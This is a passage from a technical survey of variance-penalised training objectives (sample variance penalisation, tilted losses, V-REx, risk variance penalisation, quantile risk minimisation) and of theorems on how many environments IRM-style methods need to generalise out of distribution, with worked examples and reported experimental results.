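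Suppose one policy always shows advertisement A, which the old system showed half the time, and another always shows B, which it showed 1% of the time. Losses range from $-1$ (best) to 0, and both advertisements always have a loss of $-1$. The weighted losses for A are $-2$ half the time and 0 otherwise. For B they are $-100$ in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. Both average $-1$, but the standard deviation is 1 for A and about 10 for B. With 1,000 logged decisions, the standard error is 0.03 for A and 0.31 for B. If many policies resemble B, the one with the lowest estimated risk probably ranks first by luck.

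Swaminathan and Joachims therefore cap the importance weights at a maximum and add $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the weighted losses, divided by $\sqrt n$. Their bound follows directly from Maurer and Pontil's uniform bound. Variance is more informative here than in ordinary supervised learning, because a high variance often means that the log contains little evidence about a policy. But if $\lambda$ is too large, the penalty selects a policy that never chooses any of the logged actions. Such a policy has an estimated risk of 0 and no variance, although the log contains no evidence about how well it works.

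The experiments tested the method on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. A weak model, trained on 5% of the data, chose labels for each item, and the log recorded only how many were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs. "Batch" training uses all the data at each step, and "stochastic" training uses small samples.

| Dataset | Batch, no penalty | Batch, penalty | Stochastic, no penalty | Stochastic, penalty |
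|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.193 | 1.168 | 1.519 | 1.143 |
| Yeast | 4.635 | 4.480 | 4.614 | 4.517 |
| TMC | 2.808 | 2.197 | 3.023 | 2.522 |
| LYRL | 0.921 | 0.918 | 1.118 | 0.996 |

In Swaminathan and Joachims's experiments, the variance penalty lowered test loss in all eight comparisons, by 0.3% to 25%, and every difference was statistically significant. Some of the benefit may come from easier optimisation. On the Scene dataset, switching from stochastic to batch training without the penalty lowered the loss by 0.326, almost as much as adding the penalty to stochastic training did. The results are still good evidence that penalising variance can lower test risk when the variance comes from importance weights. The paper reports no training losses, so the effect on the generalisation gap is unknown.

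### Does loss variance predict the gap?

A direct test would train many models, record the variance of each model's training losses, and check whether models with higher variance have larger generalisation gaps. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* provides a strict method for such tests. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) trained about 10,000 networks on two image datasets, varying the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training images. They then compared configurations that differed in only one setting, such as a depth of three blocks against four. They counted an error when the measure being tested was higher for the network with the smaller gap. They repeated each comparison with different random seeds and judged each measure by its worst comparison instead of its average.

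Each of the 24 measures tested failed, predicting the wrong direction for every seed in at least one comparison. The measures included the number of parameters, the size of the weights, and how much the weights can change before performance suffers. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

Most of the 24 measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the number of training images, $n$. This is a fairly easy test for a measure that divides by $\sqrt n$, as the variance term in Maurer and Pontil's bound does. A convincing test of loss variance would therefore hold $n$ fixed and change something else, such as network depth.

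Dziugaite and colleagues did not include loss variance among their measures, and its effect would be hard to test on their networks. They stopped training each network at an average cross-entropy of 0.01, when it classified nearly all the training images correctly. The variance of the 0–1 loss is therefore close to zero for every network, so it can't explain why some have larger generalisation gaps than others. The variance of the cross-entropy could still differ between networks. Its standard deviation is zero if every image has a loss of 0.01, but about 0.1 if 1% of the images have a loss of 1 and the rest have none.

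The HIV results are weak evidence against the claim. If the penalty reduced the variance of the losses as intended, the generalisation gap rose despite the lower variance. But the results come from a single dataset, and the average loss also changed a lot.

### Tilted losses

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study another objective that can reduce variance. Tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM) replaces the average loss with

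$$\frac1t\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}\Big)\;\approx\;\hat R(f)+\frac t2\,s^2\quad\text{for small } t.$$

This objective becomes ERM as $t$ approaches zero, the largest loss as $t$ goes to infinity, and the smallest loss as $t$ goes to minus infinity. In the gradient, each example has a weight proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$, which is always positive. With $t=2$, an example with a loss of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 0. Li and colleagues prove that raising $t$ slightly above zero reduces the variance of the training losses for a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, but not neural networks. For a fixed $t$, the penalty doesn't shrink as the sample grows, whereas SVP's does.

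On the HIV data, ERM had a training accuracy of 94.4% and a test accuracy of 93.4%, a gap of 1.0 point. The gap was 1.2 points both for a tilt of $t=0.1$ (94.9% and 93.7%) and for Duchi and Namkoong's method (95.1% and 93.9%). The test accuracies differ by hardly more than the standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

Much of the improvement on the rare class is also available without a penalty. Li and colleagues lowered ERM's decision threshold for the rare class, which raised test accuracy on that class from 82.2% to 91.6%. A tilt of $t=50$ did about equally well on the rare class, and its overall test accuracy was 92.4%, 0.7 points higher than the 91.7% from ERM with the lower threshold.

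There is less evidence from neural networks. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s when one digit was much rarer. With $t=100$, its test accuracy was similar to or higher than that of methods designed for unbalanced classes, but this experiment does not measure the sampling gap. *Ranked Set Sampling-Based Multilayer Perceptron* (2025) derives a bound that contains the variance of the loss and reports better results for neural networks on several datasets. Its method reduces variance by choosing the training samples differently and combining several networks, so the results don't show whether a variance penalty would work.

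### Mislabelled examples

A variance penalty gives more weight to examples with high losses, and a wrong label is a common reason for a high loss. In the example above with 100 losses, the ten examples with a loss of 1 have 10% of the total weight under ERM and 16% with the penalty. The losses alone don't show whether these examples are hard but correctly labelled, in which case the model may learn something useful from them, or mislabelled, in which case it learns more from the errors.

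Li and colleagues show both effects on the HIV data. They reduced the rare class to one example for every 20 of the common class, and then randomly reshuffled 30% of the labels. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Clean labels, rare class | Clean labels, overall | Noisy labels, rare class | Noisy labels, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3% | 88.8% | 24.0% | 83.1% |
| Duchi and Namkoong | 62.2% | 90.6% | 5.1% | 79.2% |
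| Tilting by class | 83.6% | 92.1% | 77.8% | 90.0% |

Duchi and Namkoong's method did better than ERM with clean labels but worse with noisy labels, when it recognised almost no examples of the rare class.

When labels are noisy, the opposite of a variance penalty can help. A negative tilt gives less weight to high losses and, for small $t$, amounts to subtracting a multiple of the variance. Li and colleagues used $t=-2$ to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after corrupting some of the labels. With 40% of the labels corrupted, test accuracy was 71.9% for ERM and 76.8% for the negative tilt. With 80% corrupted, it was 28.4% for ERM and 45.5% for the negative tilt. They don't report training accuracy for these runs.

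Negative tilts have theoretical guarantees too. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the difference between true risk and the tilted training objective for negative $t$, even if the loss is unbounded. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ if the loss has a bounded second moment. So a bound alone doesn't settle whether training should penalise variance or reward it.

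The last row of the table combines the two directions. Li and colleagues applied a positive tilt of 50 to the losses of the two classes, which gave more weight to the class with the higher loss. For the noisy data, they also applied a negative tilt of $-2$ to the examples within each class, which reduced the influence of probable labelling errors. This works if high losses within a class come mostly from wrong labels, while a high loss for a whole class means that the class has too little weight in training. The user has to know this in advance to choose the sign of each tilt.

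## Do the variance bounds carry over from examples to environments?

Maurer and Pontil's bound applies to any independent draws of a number between 0 and 1. The numbers are usually losses on examples, but they could be a predictor's risks in randomly drawn environments. The variance in the bound is then the variance that V-REx penalises. Krueger and his co-authors did not derive V-REx this way or cite Maurer and Pontil, so the connection is a later interpretation. It is mathematically sound, but most benchmarks have far too few environments for the bound to be useful.

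### Two parts of one variance

Applying sample variance penalisation (SVP) to the pooled data does not have the same effect as V-REx. If every environment supplies the same number of examples, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the losses within environment $e$, then

$$\text{variance of all losses}=\frac1m\sum_e\sigma_e^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

SVP penalises the whole sum (through its square root), while V-REx penalises only $\mathrm{Var}(f)$, the variance of the risks. In Colored MNIST, the colour predictor's errors have a variance of $0.125+0.0025=0.1275$, where the first term is the variance within environments and the second is the variance between them. The shape predictor's errors have a variance of 0.1875, all of it within environments. SVP therefore favours colour more strongly than ERM does, whereas the V-REx penalty favours shape.

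$\mathrm{Var}(f)$, the variance between environments, affects the sampling gap of a fixed predictor only if the environments themselves are random. If they are fixed and only the examples are random, the average training loss combines $m$ separate estimates, one per environment, and differences between the true risks add no error to any of them. With $N$ examples per environment, the variance of that average is the mean of the $\sigma_e^2$ divided by $mN$. Zheng likewise averages the within-environment variances when applying Bernstein's inequality to several environments.

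### Environments as data points

Suppose that there is a population of environments, such as all the hospitals in a country, and that the $m$ training environments are independent draws from it. Let $R_{\text{pop}}(f)$ be the average risk over the population. For a predictor fixed in advance, Maurer and Pontil's theorem then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{pop}}(f)-\bar R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)},\qquad V=\frac{m}{m-1}\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

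If the test environment is another draw from the same population, the left-hand side is the expected shift gap. The table gives the terms for $\delta=0.05$, assuming the training risks have a sample standard deviation of 0.05. The last column gives Hoeffding's allowance for comparison.

| Environments | Variance term | Last term | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.096 | 8.6 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 4.3 | 0.71 |
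| 6 | 0.055 | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 88 | 0.014 | 0.099 | 0.13 |
| 243 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.08 |

A risk cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative with fewer than ten environments, and its last term falls below 0.1 only with 88 or more. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) count the environments in two collections of benchmarks in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*. The seven datasets in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, each have three to six, including those used for testing. Only four of the ten datasets in WILDS, a collection with naturally occurring shifts, have more than 88.

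The last term is the same for every predictor, so we could drop it without changing which one has the lowest bound, and still use the variance term as a training penalty. But the last term is large because we learn very little about a population's variance from three risks. Suppose a predictor makes no errors in 80% of hospitals and always fails in the other 20%, which have a different scanner. Three randomly chosen hospitals will all have the usual scanner 51% of the time. The training risks and their variance are then zero, although the average risk in the population is 0.2.

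These figures are for a single predictor chosen before seeing the data. With 500 candidate predictors, the last term needs 233 environments to fall below 0.1. In the version for infinite sets of predictors, it needs at least 796 environments.

The analogy is most promising for excess risk. If the predictor with the lowest population risk has the same risk in every environment, Maurer and Pontil's guarantee for SVP shrinks as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of environments, apart from any growth in the complexity term. Even then, the guarantee is below 1 only with at least 142 environments. SVP also penalises the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt m$, which is not the V-REx penalty.

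We estimate each environment's risk from a finite sample, but this is a smaller problem. If we draw an environment at random and then draw $N$ examples from it, the empirical risk is a random number between 0 and 1 with expected value $R_{\text{pop}}(f)$. The bound for a fixed predictor therefore holds with estimated risks too, although sampling noise increases $V$. The shape predictor's true risks are equal, but estimates from 100 images per environment would have a variance of about 0.0019, compared with about 0.00002 for 10,000 images. A penalty computed on small batches can therefore be mostly noise.

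When the predictor is chosen by training, the estimates must be accurate for every candidate predictor at once. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), which studies predictors that may output several labels, ensures this by applying a standard uniform bound within each environment and a union bound across environments.

### The average environment and the next one

The variance penalty in the bound shrinks as the number of environments $m$ grows, while the weight of the V-REx penalty stays fixed. The bound's variance term is $s\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(m-1)}$, where $s=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$. At $\delta=0.05$, the multiplier of $s$ is 2.7 with two environments and 0.62 with twenty.

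The colour predictor has a mean risk of 0.15 and $s=0.05$, so the shape predictor, with a risk of 0.25, has the lower objective only if the multiplier on $s$ exceeds 2. The bound's penalty therefore selects shape with the two environments of Colored MNIST, but colour with twenty environments of the same two kinds. V-REx with $\lambda=100$ selects shape in both cases.

Each choice suits its purpose. If colour is wrong 10% or 20% of the time in each of twenty randomly drawn environments, its average risk in the population is probably close to 0.15, so it is the better feature on average. But an environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time is unlikely to come from that population. V-REx is designed to handle shifts larger than those in training, and no bound on the population mean covers them.

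A bound for a single new environment resembles V-REx more closely. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, use Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. If $\sigma_{\text{pop}}(f)$ is the standard deviation of the risk across the population, then with probability at least $1-\kappa$ a new environment satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}}(f)\le R_{\text{pop}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}\;\sigma_{\text{pop}}(f).$$

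For $\kappa=0.05$ the multiplier is 4.4. It does not shrink as $m$ grows, because training on more environments does not make the next one more typical. This supports a fixed penalty on differences in risk better than Maurer and Pontil's bound does.

But we don't know $\sigma_{\text{pop}}$, and Li, Gouk and Hospedales warn that reducing the variance across the training environments may not reduce it across the population. In the hospital example, the predictor often has no variance across the training hospitals, but its standard deviation across all hospitals is 0.4. Li et al. therefore replace the population variance with an upper bound that depends only on the mean risk. The resulting bound has no term for variance across environments, and they recommend ERM with ordinary regularisation, tuned on held-out environments.

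### Risk Variance Penalization

*Risk Variance Penalization*, by Xie, Ye and colleagues, does cite Maurer and Pontil. It changes V-REx by penalising the standard deviation of the risks:

$$R_{\text{RVP}}(f)=\bar R(f)+\lambda\,s .$$

The derivation resembles Duchi and Namkoong's, with environments in place of examples. If the weights $q_e$ add up to 1 and satisfy $\sum_e(mq_e-1)^2\le\rho$, the highest possible weighted risk is exactly $\bar R+s\sqrt{\rho/m}$. This formula has no remainder, unlike Duchi and Namkoong's, because the weights can be negative, as in MM-REx.

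With two environments, $s=|R_1-R_2|/2$, so Risk Variance Penalization (RVP) is the same as MM-REx with $\lambda=1-2q_{\min}$. On Colored MNIST, RVP therefore stops using colour once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, whereas V-REx only uses it less as its penalty weight increases.

Xie and colleagues also call the two methods equivalent with more environments. This is too strong, because MM-REx penalises the distance between the highest risk and the mean, and the $\lambda$ that makes the two objectives equal depends on the predictor. For $q_{\min}=-1$, it is 4.9 if the risks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but 5.7 if they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. One of their theorems gives a $\lambda$, independent of the sampled data, for which MM-REx is at least as large as RVP with high probability. But if losses lie between 0 and 1 and the population standard deviation of the risks is 0.05, the theorem's stated failure probability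 is below 5% only with more than 9,500 environments.

The main practical advantage of RVP is a rule for choosing $\lambda$. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent risks is approximately normally distributed. Setting $\lambda=z/\sqrt m$, where $z$ is the normal quantile for the desired confidence, therefore makes the objective an approximate upper limit for $R_{\text{pop}}(f)$. For 97.5% confidence and three environments, $\lambda=1.96/\sqrt3=1.13$. RVP then applies SVP to environments, with a normal approximation instead of the bound's large last term.

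That approximation is poor for three environments. Even if the risks were exactly normally distributed, $\lambda=1.13$ would give only about 87% confidence, and 97.5% would require $\lambda=3.04$. With the two environments of Colored MNIST, the rule gives $\lambda=1.39$, which is below the threshold of 2, so RVP would select colour. Xie and colleagues got RVP to use shape on that dataset, but they reported the best accuracy reached during training and noted that it depended heavily on $\lambda$.

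They tested the rule on PACS, a set of images in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained on three styles at a time and recorded the worst test accuracy over all four. Averaged over the four held-out styles, this accuracy was 86.2% for ERM and 87.0% for RVP with $\lambda=1.13$. With $\lambda=10$ it was also 87.0%, and with $\lambda=100$ it was 83.5%. These results are weak evidence for the rule, because the differences between repeated runs were often larger than the gain over ERM and the accuracies were again taken from the best point during training.

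### Quantile risk minimisation

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, also assume a population of environments, but they aim for low risk in most environments instead of a low average. They find the level that each predictor's risk stays below in a fraction $\alpha$ of environments, and choose the predictor with the lowest such level. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ minimises the median risk and $\alpha=1$ the worst-case risk.

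With few training environments, the observed risks alone do not determine a high quantile. Eastwood and colleagues therefore replace each risk with a small bell curve and use the quantile of the combined distribution. Its upper tail extends past the highest training risk, so the method extrapolates, as V-REx does. A simpler version fits one normal distribution to the risks and minimises

$$\bar R(f)+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\sqrt V ,$$

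where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the standard normal quantile, for example 1.96 for $\alpha=0.975$. This is nearly RVP without the division by $\sqrt m$. The division is missing because the target is the risk in a new environment, which does not become less variable as the training set grows.

The V-REx penalty can be written as $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(f)=(\lambda s)\,s$, so $\lambda s$ takes the place of $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ in the formula, if we ignore the difference between dividing by $m$ and by $m-1$. With $\lambda=100$ and $s=0.05$, $\lambda s$ is 5, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ extremely close to 1. If $s$ falls to 0.005, $\lambda s$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is only 0.69. V-REx therefore corresponds to a very conservative $\alpha$ when a predictor's risks differ widely, and a much less conservative one when they are close.

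On Colored MNIST, the normal version selects shape over colour when $\alpha$ is above about 0.92. Here $\alpha$ only sets the strength of a penalty. We can't interpret it as a probability, because the colour predictor's test error of 0.90 is more than ten standard deviations above the mean of the normal distribution fitted to the two training risks.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one for all predictors at once, given enough environments and enough examples in each, but they acknowledge that the bound is tight only with many environments. In a simulation with 1,000 environments, the model trained for each quantile did best at that quantile, and the estimates became less accurate with fewer environments.

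Two WILDS datasets have enough environments for a realistic test. In iWildCam, the task is to identify animals in photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones. With $\alpha=0.90$, the 90% quantile of the risk at the new cameras fell from 2.73 under ERM to 1.81, and the mean risk fell from 1.31 to 0.98. OGB-MolPCBA has 44,930 training environments, each a small group of molecules. There the mean risk was 0.052, compared with 0.051 for ERM, and the 90% quantile fell only from 0.13 to 0.12, but the worst risk in any test environment fell from 16.0 to 10.8. Penalising the upper tail of the risks can therefore help in the worst environments even when it doesn't reduce the average risk.

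### Variance across tasks

A similar penalty exists for multi-task learning, where the training and test tasks are the same. In *BanditMTL*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021) minimise the mean training loss over $T$ tasks plus the square root of $\rho$ times the variance of the task losses. They argue that a large variance causes a model to overfit some tasks and underfit others. In their example, the training loss approaches 0 on one task and 0.5 on another.

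Mao and colleagues derive the method by reweighting tasks, much as Duchi and Namkoong reweight examples. They do not use a bound on the generalisation gap, and it is unclear whether the variance across tasks should control that gap. As with the fixed environments above, the tasks are fixed, so differences between their true risks add nothing to the sampling gap of a fixed model. A model could also have equal training losses on two tasks and badly overfit both.

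Even a bound that contained the variance across tasks might not justify the penalty. A proof that covers every model in a class can easily produce a bound that depends on the largest variance of any model in the class. That maximum is a property of the class, so training cannot reduce it by choosing a model whose losses are similar across tasks. Maurer and Pontil's uniform bound avoids this problem because it contains the sample variance of the chosen model.

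Also, the reweighting approximates a variance penalty only when the weights stay close to equal. The experiments used $\rho=1.2$, which allows one task to have up to 97% of the weight when there are four tasks and up to 68% when there are fourteen. With four tasks, the reweighting is almost the same as minimising the worst task's loss.

BanditMTL had higher test accuracy than equal weighting and six other methods in all 14 tasks of classifying product reviews as positive or negative, and in three of four tasks of classifying newsgroup posts by topic. Each review task covered a different product category, so the 14 tasks could also count as environments of a single task. But BanditMTL gives each category its own output layer and was tested on the same categories it was trained on, so the experiment does not measure a shift gap. Higher test accuracy also does not show that the sampling gap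 shrank.

### How many environments are needed?

The main theorem of Li, Gouk and Hospedales separates the effect of more examples from that of more environments. For losses between 0 and 1 that do not change too abruptly with the prediction, it states that with probability at least $1-2\delta$ every predictor in the class satisfies

$$R_{\text{pop}}(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathcal R_{mN}+2\mathcal R_m+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mN}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

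Here $\mathcal R_k$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise on $k$ data points. More examples per environment shrink only the terms with $mN$. At 95% confidence, the last term is 2.6 with three environments and falls below 0.1 only at 1,972 environments.

The same approach bounds the excess risk of ERM, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{mN}+1/\sqrt m$ for typical classes. Li, Gouk and Hospedales argue that any method said to have a theoretical advantage over ERM should either have a faster rate or come with a proof that its predictors extrapolate to new environments.

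Two papers by Hong Zheng claim more encouraging results for small samples, but both have serious errors. Zheng first claims that the number of examples needed per environment falls in proportion to $1/m$ until it reaches a minimum. The proof assumes that one shared classifier has a training loss no higher than the average loss when each environment has its own best classifier, but the shared classifier's loss is actually at least as high. If the label is always 0 in half the environments and always 1 in the other half, the separate classifiers make no errors, but a shared constant prediction is wrong half the time. Yet the theorem implies that the shared prediction's excess loss approaches zero as the numbers of environments and examples grow.

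The other paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), bases its guarantees on stability. A predictor has stability $\beta$ if replacing the data of one environment changes its average loss by at most $\beta$. For losses between 0 and 1, every predictor has $\beta=1/m$, where $m$ is the number of environments. With ten environments of ten examples each, the theorem then implies that the average loss exceeds its expected value by 0.0122 or more at most 5% of the time. If every loss is a fair coin flip, this happens 38% of the time. Applied correctly to randomly drawn environments, the inequality used in the proof gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, which is Hoeffding's bound with the number of environments $m$ in place of the number of examples $n$.

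Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a limit that applies to every learning method, even with unlimited data from each environment. In their construction, each environment randomly assigns one of two labels to each of $k$ inputs, and the learner has to find the more likely label for each input. Further examples from the same environment only repeat its labels, so each environment provides a single random draw per input. If the two labels can be almost equally likely, the worst-case excess risk with $m$ environments is at least a constant times $\sqrt{(k-1)/m}$. Halving the excess risk can therefore require four times as many environments.

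Their theorem does not support their conclusion that future methods will also fail on benchmarks with few environments, including Colored MNIST. It concerns the worst possible population and applies only when there are at least as many environments as the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility. In experiments by Eastwood and colleagues, V-REx reached 71.6% on Colored MNIST with only two training environments, after initial training with ERM, compared with 72.1% for a model trained on grey digits.

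More environments improved test accuracy in Wang, Wu and Zhang's own experiments. They created versions of Colored MNIST in which the probability of the wrong colour varied randomly between 0 and 1 across the training environments and was 0.5 in the test environment. ERM's test accuracy rose from 67.0% with four environments to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. IRM, with default settings, rose from 55.0% to 72.9% but stayed below ERM throughout. They did not test V-REx. The test environment was in the middle of the training range, so this was an easier problem than the original Colored MNIST, whose test environment is far outside its training range.

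Dwork and colleagues count environments more precisely with the *domain shattering dimension*. Its definition uses an error threshold $\tau$, such as 0.3, and a margin $\alpha$ (unrelated to the quantile above). A class of predictors shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some predictor has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment in one part and above $\tau$ in every environment in the other. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. It is large if success in some environments reveals little about success in others, and it is 1 if all the environments are sufficiently similar. It is at most about the VC dimension times $\ln(1/\alpha)$.

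If some predictor in the class has an error sufficiently far below $\tau$ in every environment, minimising the worst training error, as group DRO does, finds one that exceeds $\tau$ in only a small fraction of the population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that fraction is at most of order

$$\frac{d\ln^2 m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

Dwork and her co-authors also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a factor of $\ln^2 m$, if the threshold is slightly stricter and the population may include a few extra environments.

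A small example shows why ERM does not have the same guarantee. One predictor has an error of 0.3 everywhere, and another has an error of 0 in half the environments and 0.5 in the rest. ERM chooses the second because its mean error is 0.25. V-REx chooses the first if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. Group DRO also chooses the first, so the guarantee does not depend on a variance penalty. The guarantee requires the new environment to come from the same population as the training ones, and group DRO selects colour on Colored MNIST.

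*Rural Readiness* drops the assumption that environments are drawn at random and lets an adversary choose them. Its lower bounds on the number of training examples hold even in the easier case where a classifier that fits all the training environments also fits the new one.

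## When do equal risks or invariant classifiers identify the right features?

If every training environment supplies unlimited data and training finds the exact solution, the sampling gap is zero. The solution may still use features that become unreliable in new environments. Theorems for both IRM and V-REx rule this out, but they require many environments or strong assumptions about how the environments differ. Counterexamples show that without these conditions, the solution can rely on the wrong features.

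### IRM in linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues prove their main guarantee for data from a linear model, in which the label is a weighted sum of some hidden variables plus noise independent of them. Other hidden variables may be correlated with the noise, which makes them spurious. The learner observes $d$ inputs that mix the two kinds of variable and looks for a linear representation $\Phi$ on which one linear classifier is optimal in every training environment. The rank $r$ of $\Phi$ is the number of linearly independent features it keeps.

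The theorem states that such a classifier is optimal in *all* environments of the model, including unseen ones, if the number of training environments satisfies

$$m>d-r+\frac dr$$

and they are in "linear general position", which rules out environments that differ in too few directions. Each environment adds an equation that the solution must satisfy, and with enough different equations only the invariant solutions remain. With ten inputs, the theorem requires 20 environments for a representation of rank 1, eight for rank 5 and two for rank 10.

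Arjovsky and his co-authors call this result pessimistic, because IRM often needed fewer environments in practice. In one of their simulations, ten of the 20 inputs caused the label. The theorem would require 13 environments for a representation of rank 10, but with only three, IRM recovered the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight versions of the simulation. They tried to extend the theorem to non-linear representations but could not find a suitable diversity condition.

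### Equal risks and the causes of the label

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives a comparable theorem for V-REx with linear models. An environment can be an *intervention* that sets one input to a fixed value, regardless of what would normally determine it, while the label still depends on its causes in the same way. If there are three different interventions on each input, a linear predictor with equal squared error in all environments must have the true causal weights.

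The proof looks at what a wrong weight does to the error. Let $\alpha_i$ be the difference between the true weight of input $x_i$ and the predictor's weight, so that the prediction error is $\sum_i\alpha_i x_i+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the label's noise. Suppose some $\alpha_i$ are not zero. Among those inputs, choose an $x_j$ that does not influence any of the others. An intervention that sets $x_j$ to the value $t$ leaves the rest of the error, $S=\sum_{i\ne j}\alpha_i x_i+\varepsilon$, unchanged. The risk is then

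$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_j t+S)^2\big]=\alpha_j^2t^2+2\alpha_j\,\mathbb{E}[S]\,t+\mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

This is a quadratic in $t$, so it can take the same value at two settings of $x_j$ but not at three. For example, if $\alpha_j=0.5$ and $S$ has mean zero, the risks are equal at $t=1$ and $t=-1$ but higher at $t=2$. The risks can therefore be equal under three interventions only if $\alpha_j=0$, which contradicts the choice of $x_j$.

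Ten inputs would require 30 such environments. A researcher in a laboratory might be able to set each variable to three values in turn, but photographs from different countries don't come from interventions on single inputs.

A second theorem drops the linear model but assumes that the predictor has equal risk under every possible intervention on the inputs, of which there are infinitely many. It also assumes that the loss is a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true probabilities. Finally, it assumes that the label is equally hard to predict at every input, even for someone who knows how it depends on its causes.

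Under these assumptions, the true causal mechanism has the same risk in every environment. Any other predictor gives the wrong probabilities at some input $x$, so it has a higher risk than the mechanism in the environment where the intervention always sets the input to $x$. If the predictor's risks are all equal, they are all higher than the mechanism's. The causal mechanism is therefore the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk.

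Krueger and colleagues offer this theorem only as insight into the link between equal risks and causes. The theorem gives no reason to prefer V-REx to group DRO because, by the same argument, the causal mechanism also has the lowest worst-case risk over these environments. ERM can still fail, since its solution depends on how much data comes from each environment.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find the exact number of environments that IRM needs in a simple classification model. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. Each example has some invariant features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and $k$ environmental features, whose means given the label differ between environments. All features are normally distributed, and the learner observes an invertible linear mixture of them.

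Apart from degenerate cases, IRM's solution uses only the invariant features if there are more than $k$ environments. If there are $k$ or fewer environments and their means are linearly independent, the solution also relies on environmental features.

A small case with $k=2$ shows why. The invariant feature has mean $y$, where $y$ is the label, and every feature has variance 1. The two environmental features have means $(2y,\,y)$ in the first environment and $(y,\,2y)$ in the second, so each one's relationship to the label changes between environments. But their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so the best classifier on the sum is the same in both. The sum therefore meets IRM's condition for an invariant feature. The classifier's risk is also the same in both environments, so the V-REx penalty is zero.

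The sum also predicts better in training, with an error of about 2% compared with 16% for the invariant feature. A predictor that combines the two has an error of about 1%. If the means in a new environment are $(-2y,\,-y)$, the combined predictor is wrong 93% of the time, while the invariant feature still has an error of 16%. A third training environment with means $(3y,\,y)$ would have exposed the problem, because the sum would have mean $4y$ there and no other combination of the two features in the sum has a constant mean.

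This count is lower than the one in IRM's own theorem. With five invariant and five environmental features, Rosenfeld and colleagues require six environments, while the formula above, with $d=10$ and $r=5$, requires eight. They also object that the earlier theorem depends on the rank of the representation, which the IRM objective does not control. But the usual photograph benchmarks have far fewer environments than even the lower count requires, because backgrounds can vary in hundreds of ways.

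Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, so it meets the requirement of one environment per environmental feature. That requirement isn't universal, though. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) consider inputs that can take only finitely many values. They assume that a few parameters determine each environment and that the probability of each input and label is an analytic function of those parameters, which means that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. They prove that almost any two such environments are enough for IRM to find exactly the features that are invariant across all environments of this kind. The result assumes unrestricted classifiers, so it applies to the original IRM problem and not to IRMv1. For infinitely many input values, their proof needs a continuous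 range of training environments.

### A non-linear predictor that passes the test

With non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's condition but fails in new environments. It uses only the invariant features when the environmental features fall within a ball around their average for any class in any training environment. Otherwise, it uses all the features, as ERM does.

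In high dimensions, nearly all training examples lie inside the balls. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, a typical example is about 32 units from the centre of its ball. If the radius is 39, the fraction outside is at most about 3 in $10^{14}$. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is negligible. No realistic sample would contain an example that distinguishes this predictor from the ideal one. The paper extends the result to penalties on the variance of risks.

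In a new environment whose averages are far from all the training averages, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is also strongly reversed, the predictor's error can exceed 97%.

This shows that a low penalty does not guarantee invariance, but it does not show that training would find such a predictor. Gradient descent would have to produce a network whose rule changes just where the training data end. The construction also needs regions of the input space that contain no training data. Colored MNIST has no such gaps in colour, because red and green digits of every class occur in both training environments. A guarantee for non-linear models would have to assume this kind of overlap or restrict which functions the model can represent.

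### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

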